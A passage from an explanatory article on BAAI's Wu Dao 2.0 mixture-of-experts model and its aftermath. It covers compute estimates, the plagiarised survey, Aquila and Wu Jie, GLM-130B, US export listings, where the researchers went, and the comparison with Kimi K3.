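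This is probably the most useful comparison for interpreting BAAI's headline. It means that a trillion-parameter mixture of experts was comparable to dense models with several billion parameters and could be expected to outperform them, but it gives no reason to expect such a model to outperform a dense one with 175 billion. In the hypothetical case above, even the most generous factor, four, would make Wu Dao 2.0's training equivalent to about a quarter of GPT-3's.

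Later experiments found gains of a similar size. *OLMoE* (2024) compared a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that used 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters at a time. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the compute. The saving in time was smaller, because the memory taken up by idle experts reduced the number of tokens the model processed per second.

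Adding more experts also brings diminishing returns. Huawei's engineers tried both 256 and 512 experts per layer when they designed Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters. Doubling the number brought "limited gains", according to a caption that the Chinese blog post *LLMs之MoE* reproduces. They settled on 256.

Still, BAAI was right to see promise in mixtures of experts, which later became standard for the largest language models. The engineering was valuable too. Spreading a model over a Sunway supercomputer meant writing software for processors that the usual AI tools did not support, and it gave Chinese researchers experience with an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Tang told Smith that some of the code would not run on an ordinary computer.

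Chinese developers soon matched GPT-3's training compute as well. In October 2021 the server manufacturer Inspur published Yuan 1.0, which took 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to train, about 12 per cent more than GPT-3. It had 245 billion parameters, a seventh of Wu Dao 2.0's count.

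## What became of the project and its people

BAAI apparently never released the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and no outside test of it appeared. Tang told Craig Smith in a January 2022 interview that public access would probably come later. In his slides *Wudao*, which cite papers from 2022, Tang invites the audience to download Wu Dao models and to call the system over the internet. On one slide he calls Wu Dao 2.0 "one of the largest models", a more modest claim than BAAI made at the launch.

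It is not known what the partner companies did with the copies they took away on hard disks. The slides mention deployment on PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform, and plans to explore uses in customer service at Alipay, the payments company. Both appear under the heading "FastMoE", so they may refer to the training software rather than the model.

The people who trained the model later gave an outline of its design. Tsinghua KEG, the university research group that Tang leads, wrote in 2022 that it had started from a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. Engineers usually do this by copying one block in each layer many times and keeping a single copy of everything else. If F is the number of parameters in the copied blocks of the original model, then:

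480 × F + (4.8 billion − F) ≈ 1.75 trillion, so F ≈ 3.6 billion

The model would use 4.8 billion parameters with one expert per token, the same as the dense original, and about 8.4 billion with two. Both figures are a little below those based on BaGuaLu's dimensions, so the estimated compute for one pass through BAAI's text falls only slightly, from a fifteenth of GPT-3's training compute to an eighteenth.

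The group that built Wu Dao 2.0 also wrote that mixture-of-experts models "do not perform as well as dense models of the same scale", so it did not consider the model equivalent to ten GPT-3s.

### The copied survey

In March 2022 BAAI published *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a 200-page survey of large-model research by about 100 authors. On 8 April Carlini (2022), in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, showed that the survey contained paragraphs from other people's papers, including one about removing duplicated text from training data that Carlini, a researcher at Google, had co-written.

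One of Carlini's co-authors had noticed that parts of the survey sounded familiar. Carlini then collected the text of almost every paper accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences and searched it with the duplicate-finding software from his own paper. He looked for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper, which excluded stock phrases. He found copying from at least a dozen papers. One passage in the survey dropped a percent sign, changing "over 1% of the data" to "over 1 of the data".

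BAAI apologised, according to the American research organisation CNA. Sha Yuan withdrew the survey on 20 April. By then Carlini had asked readers not to start a witch hunt. He pointed out that roughly 1 per cent of published papers in the field had a higher share of copied text, and that no outsider knew what had happened among so many authors. Some junior authors might have thought a citation was enough, or felt pressure to deliver on time.

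The survey copied descriptions of research but did not claim the methods as its own, so the case has little bearing on whether Wu Dao's models worked. It was still awkward for the laboratory, because outsiders could judge its largest model only by the laboratory's own account.

### Wu Dao 3.0

In June 2023, BAAI released Wu Dao 3.0, its next project under the Wu Dao name. It was a set of much smaller open, dense language models called Aquila. *China's LLMs Open Up* lists chat versions with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. BAAI offers the trained weights for download on its *Aquila-33B* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

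IEEE Spectrum's *The Long and Mostly Short of China's Newest GPT* (2023), based largely on anonymous sources in the project, gave several reasons for the change. Hejuan Zhao, founder of the Chinese technology publisher TMTPost, said that high costs, chip sanctions and regulation made it impossible to use models like Wu Dao 2.0. The United States had restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 chips, and small models need fewer chips. The sources also said that BAAI, as a non-profit, would gain little from training another very large model, while Chinese start-ups could build products on small free models.

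Cost is the best supported of these reasons. Tang had already given it in January 2022, months before the United States restricted the A100.

The move away from very large models was also smaller than the total parameter counts suggest. Aquila-33B has about a fiftieth of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters, but it uses all of them on every token, about seven times as many as the largest Wu Dao 2.0 model would use with one expert per token.

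Aquila attracted little attention in China. IEEE Spectrum suggested this was because Meta already offered open models of similar size. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei dominated the Chinese market and kept their strongest models to themselves. BAAI said it hoped to build something like Linux, the free operating system that many companies maintain together.

### From Wu Dao to Wu Jie

After Aquila, BAAI turned towards models of the physical world. It named the new series Wu Jie (悟界), replacing the character for "way" with one for "world" or "realm". China.org.cn's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) dates the series to June 2025, when BAAI released models for robots, brain science and the physical world. Leiphone's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), a Chinese report on the academy's June 2026 conference, dates it to 2024. The dates may differ because Emu3, which BAAI released in 2024,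 now counts as part of the series.

A world model predicts how a situation will change, such as where a cup will go when a robot's hand pushes it. At the 2026 conference, BAAI described world models as the next stage for AI, a move from predicting the next token, as language models do, to predicting the next physical state. It sorted existing approaches by whether they predict or reconstruct words, pixels, three-dimensional shapes or compressed visual features. In BAAI's view, none of these amounts to learning how the physical world behaves.

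Some of the new work builds on ideas from Wu Dao. Emu3.5, from October 2025, learns text, images and video by predicting the next token, much as CogView did with captions and pictures. *Nature* published the Emu research in January 2026. Brainμ 1.0 converts recordings of brain activity from humans, macaques and mice into tokens and applies the same method to them. OpenComplex 2.5 models proteins that have no fixed shape, for use in drug discovery. Wen Su, one of the original Wu Dao models, also dealt with proteins.

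BAAI presented RoboBrain and RoboOS for robots, and an early version of Physis, a general world model. It has continued to claim records. According to Leiphone, it called Brainμ and Physis the first of their kind in the world, and said its collection of brain data, at more than a trillion tokens, was the largest.

The academy has also kept working on ways to run models without depending on one chipmaker. Its FlagOS software supports 32 chips from 18 manufacturers, so developers do not have to adapt each model to each chip separately. BAAI says it has released more than 200 open models, which have been downloaded over a billion times. Huang, its first head, now chairs the academy, and Wang Zhongyuan runs it.

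### GLM-130B

Tang's group at Tsinghua, KEG, went back to dense models. In December 2021 it decided to train one in Chinese and English that anyone could download and run on a single server. At first no organisation would pay for it. Test runs began in January 2022 and kept failing, because hardware broke down at random and the corrections to the parameters sometimes grew out of control. The group admitted it had badly underestimated the difference between training a model with 10 billion parameters and one with 100 billion.

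While it looked for computing power, the group got its code running on four kinds of processor, including Huawei's Ascend chips and the Sunway. In April, Zhipu AI, the start-up from Tang's group, agreed to sponsor the work. Training started on 6 May on 96 servers with eight A100 chips each, and lasted two months. The result, GLM-130B, had 130 billion parameters and had trained on 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese and half English. The same rule as before gives its training compute:

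6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

GLM-130B had only a thirteenth of Wu Dao 2.0's total parameters, but it received almost exactly as much training compute as GPT-3.

GLM-130B scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, when given five examples of each task, 0.9 points above GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2 per cent, against 76.2 for GPT-3 and 77.9 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The comparison with GPT-3 is slightly uneven because 5 per cent of GLM-130B's training used worked tasks with instructions, while GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text.

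Tsinghua's KEG group matched GPT-3 with GLM-130B about two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, but by then the best American and British models were well ahead. DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU with little more than half as many parameters as GLM-130B. The KEG group cited the Chinchilla research and estimated that GLM-130B should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times the number used.

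The group made the weights public, and outsiders used them. According to Tang's slides *GLM*, GLM-130B was the only Asian model in Stanford University's comparison of leading language models, and Stanford found it about as accurate as GPT-3. The slides show why Tang's group wanted a larger dense model. When the group asked for the price of five pounds of watermelon at 10 yuan a pound, an earlier version with 10 billion parameters answered 30 yuan, while GLM-130B gave the correct answer of 50 yuan.

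OpenAI had advanced again by the time that comparison appeared. Tang concedes in his slides that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed his group's research was still a generation behind. He pairs ChatGLM with ChatGPT, CogView with DALL-E, and CodeGeeX with Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The pairings fit the view of Toner and her co-authors that Chinese laboratories advanced by following American ones. Tang also rates the May 2024 version of GLM-4 as level with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023. On Tang's evidence, the lag had shrunk from about two years to about six months.

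### The US Entity List

Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, turned the group's research into a business. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled goods. In its notice of 16 January (Federal Register, 2025), the government listed ten companies, most with Zhipu in their names, and said they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

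BAAI followed on 25 March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cites it for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. According to the notice, BAAI and a second company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes", but it does not specify what each did. It also does not name any model or describe any military project, so it is unclear whether Wu Dao played any part in the decision.

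The restrictions require suppliers to get a licence for every item that falls under the US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and officials will refuse applications by default. The same notice added six subsidiaries of Inspur, whose parent company was already on the list.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI said it was shocked that the list now included "a private non-profit scientific research institution". It called the decision wrong and without factual basis, and asked the United States to withdraw it. BAAI is a non-profit, but "private" is a questionable description of an academy that the Beijing authorities set up and financed. Public funding does not prove military work, however, and the American notice contains no evidence that would settle the matter.

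### Where the researchers went

The credits at the end of Tang's slides *Wudao* include several people who later became prominent in Chinese AI. Yang Zhilin, listed with Tang at the head of the Wen Hui team, co-wrote the papers on GLM, P-tuning and FastMoE. He later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Liu Zhiyuan, who is listed first for the Chinese language model Wen Yuan, remained at Tsinghua and became chief scientist of ModelBest, a company founded in August 2022. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that three people behind a Stanford project had taken material from ModelBest's open model, MiniCPM. Liu noted that two of them were undergraduates and said it would be a virtue if they admitted the mistake and made amends.

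Lin Junyang is credited on both Wen Hui and the trillion-parameter model. He was already working for Alibaba. *Meet M6*, a paper by Lin, Men and colleagues on the model that Alibaba built with Tsinghua, lists the company as his affiliation. He later worked on Alibaba's Qwen models.

The project gave Tang, Liu and Lin practice in running very large training jobs when few people in China had any, but nobody can say how much difference that made to their careers. Tang and Liu already had posts at Tsinghua, Lin had one at Alibaba, and all three worked on other large models in the same years.

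Their companies are now among the leaders in China, though they do not claim to lead the world. In January 2026, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* reported on a discussion between Alibaba, Tencent, Kimi and Zhipu (also known in English as Knowledge Atlas). China's chance of taking the lead was estimated there at 20 per cent at most.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) reported that it had overtaken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, as the largest open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly smaller than Wu Dao 2.0, which was announced five years before K3.

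| | Largest Wu Dao 2.0 model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.75 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | about 4.8 billion (estimate, one expert per token) | 104.2 billion |
| Experts | 480 | 896, of which 16 process each token |
| Weights | never released | public since 27 July 2026 |

K3 has about 1.6 times as many total parameters as Wu Dao 2.0 but uses roughly 22 times as many on each token. The K3 figures come from Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, which drew on Moonshot's technical report.

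Moonshot still advertises size. It told Cui (2026), in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, that more parameters raise the ceiling on a model's ability, and compared them to connections in the brain. Yang (2026) reported in *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数* that Moonshot also noted Kimi models had held the size record among open models for nine of the previous twelve months. But Moonshot gave much more information alongside the total than BAAI had in 2021. It said changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. In Moonshot's tests, K3 ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of every other model.

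Ifeng Technology's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) notes that developers may download and modify K3 under Moonshot's licence, so outsiders can run their own tests on it. This takes a lot of hardware, since the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens K3 was trained on, or how many chips the training used and for how long, so outsiders can only guess at the training compute, as with Wu Dao 2.0.
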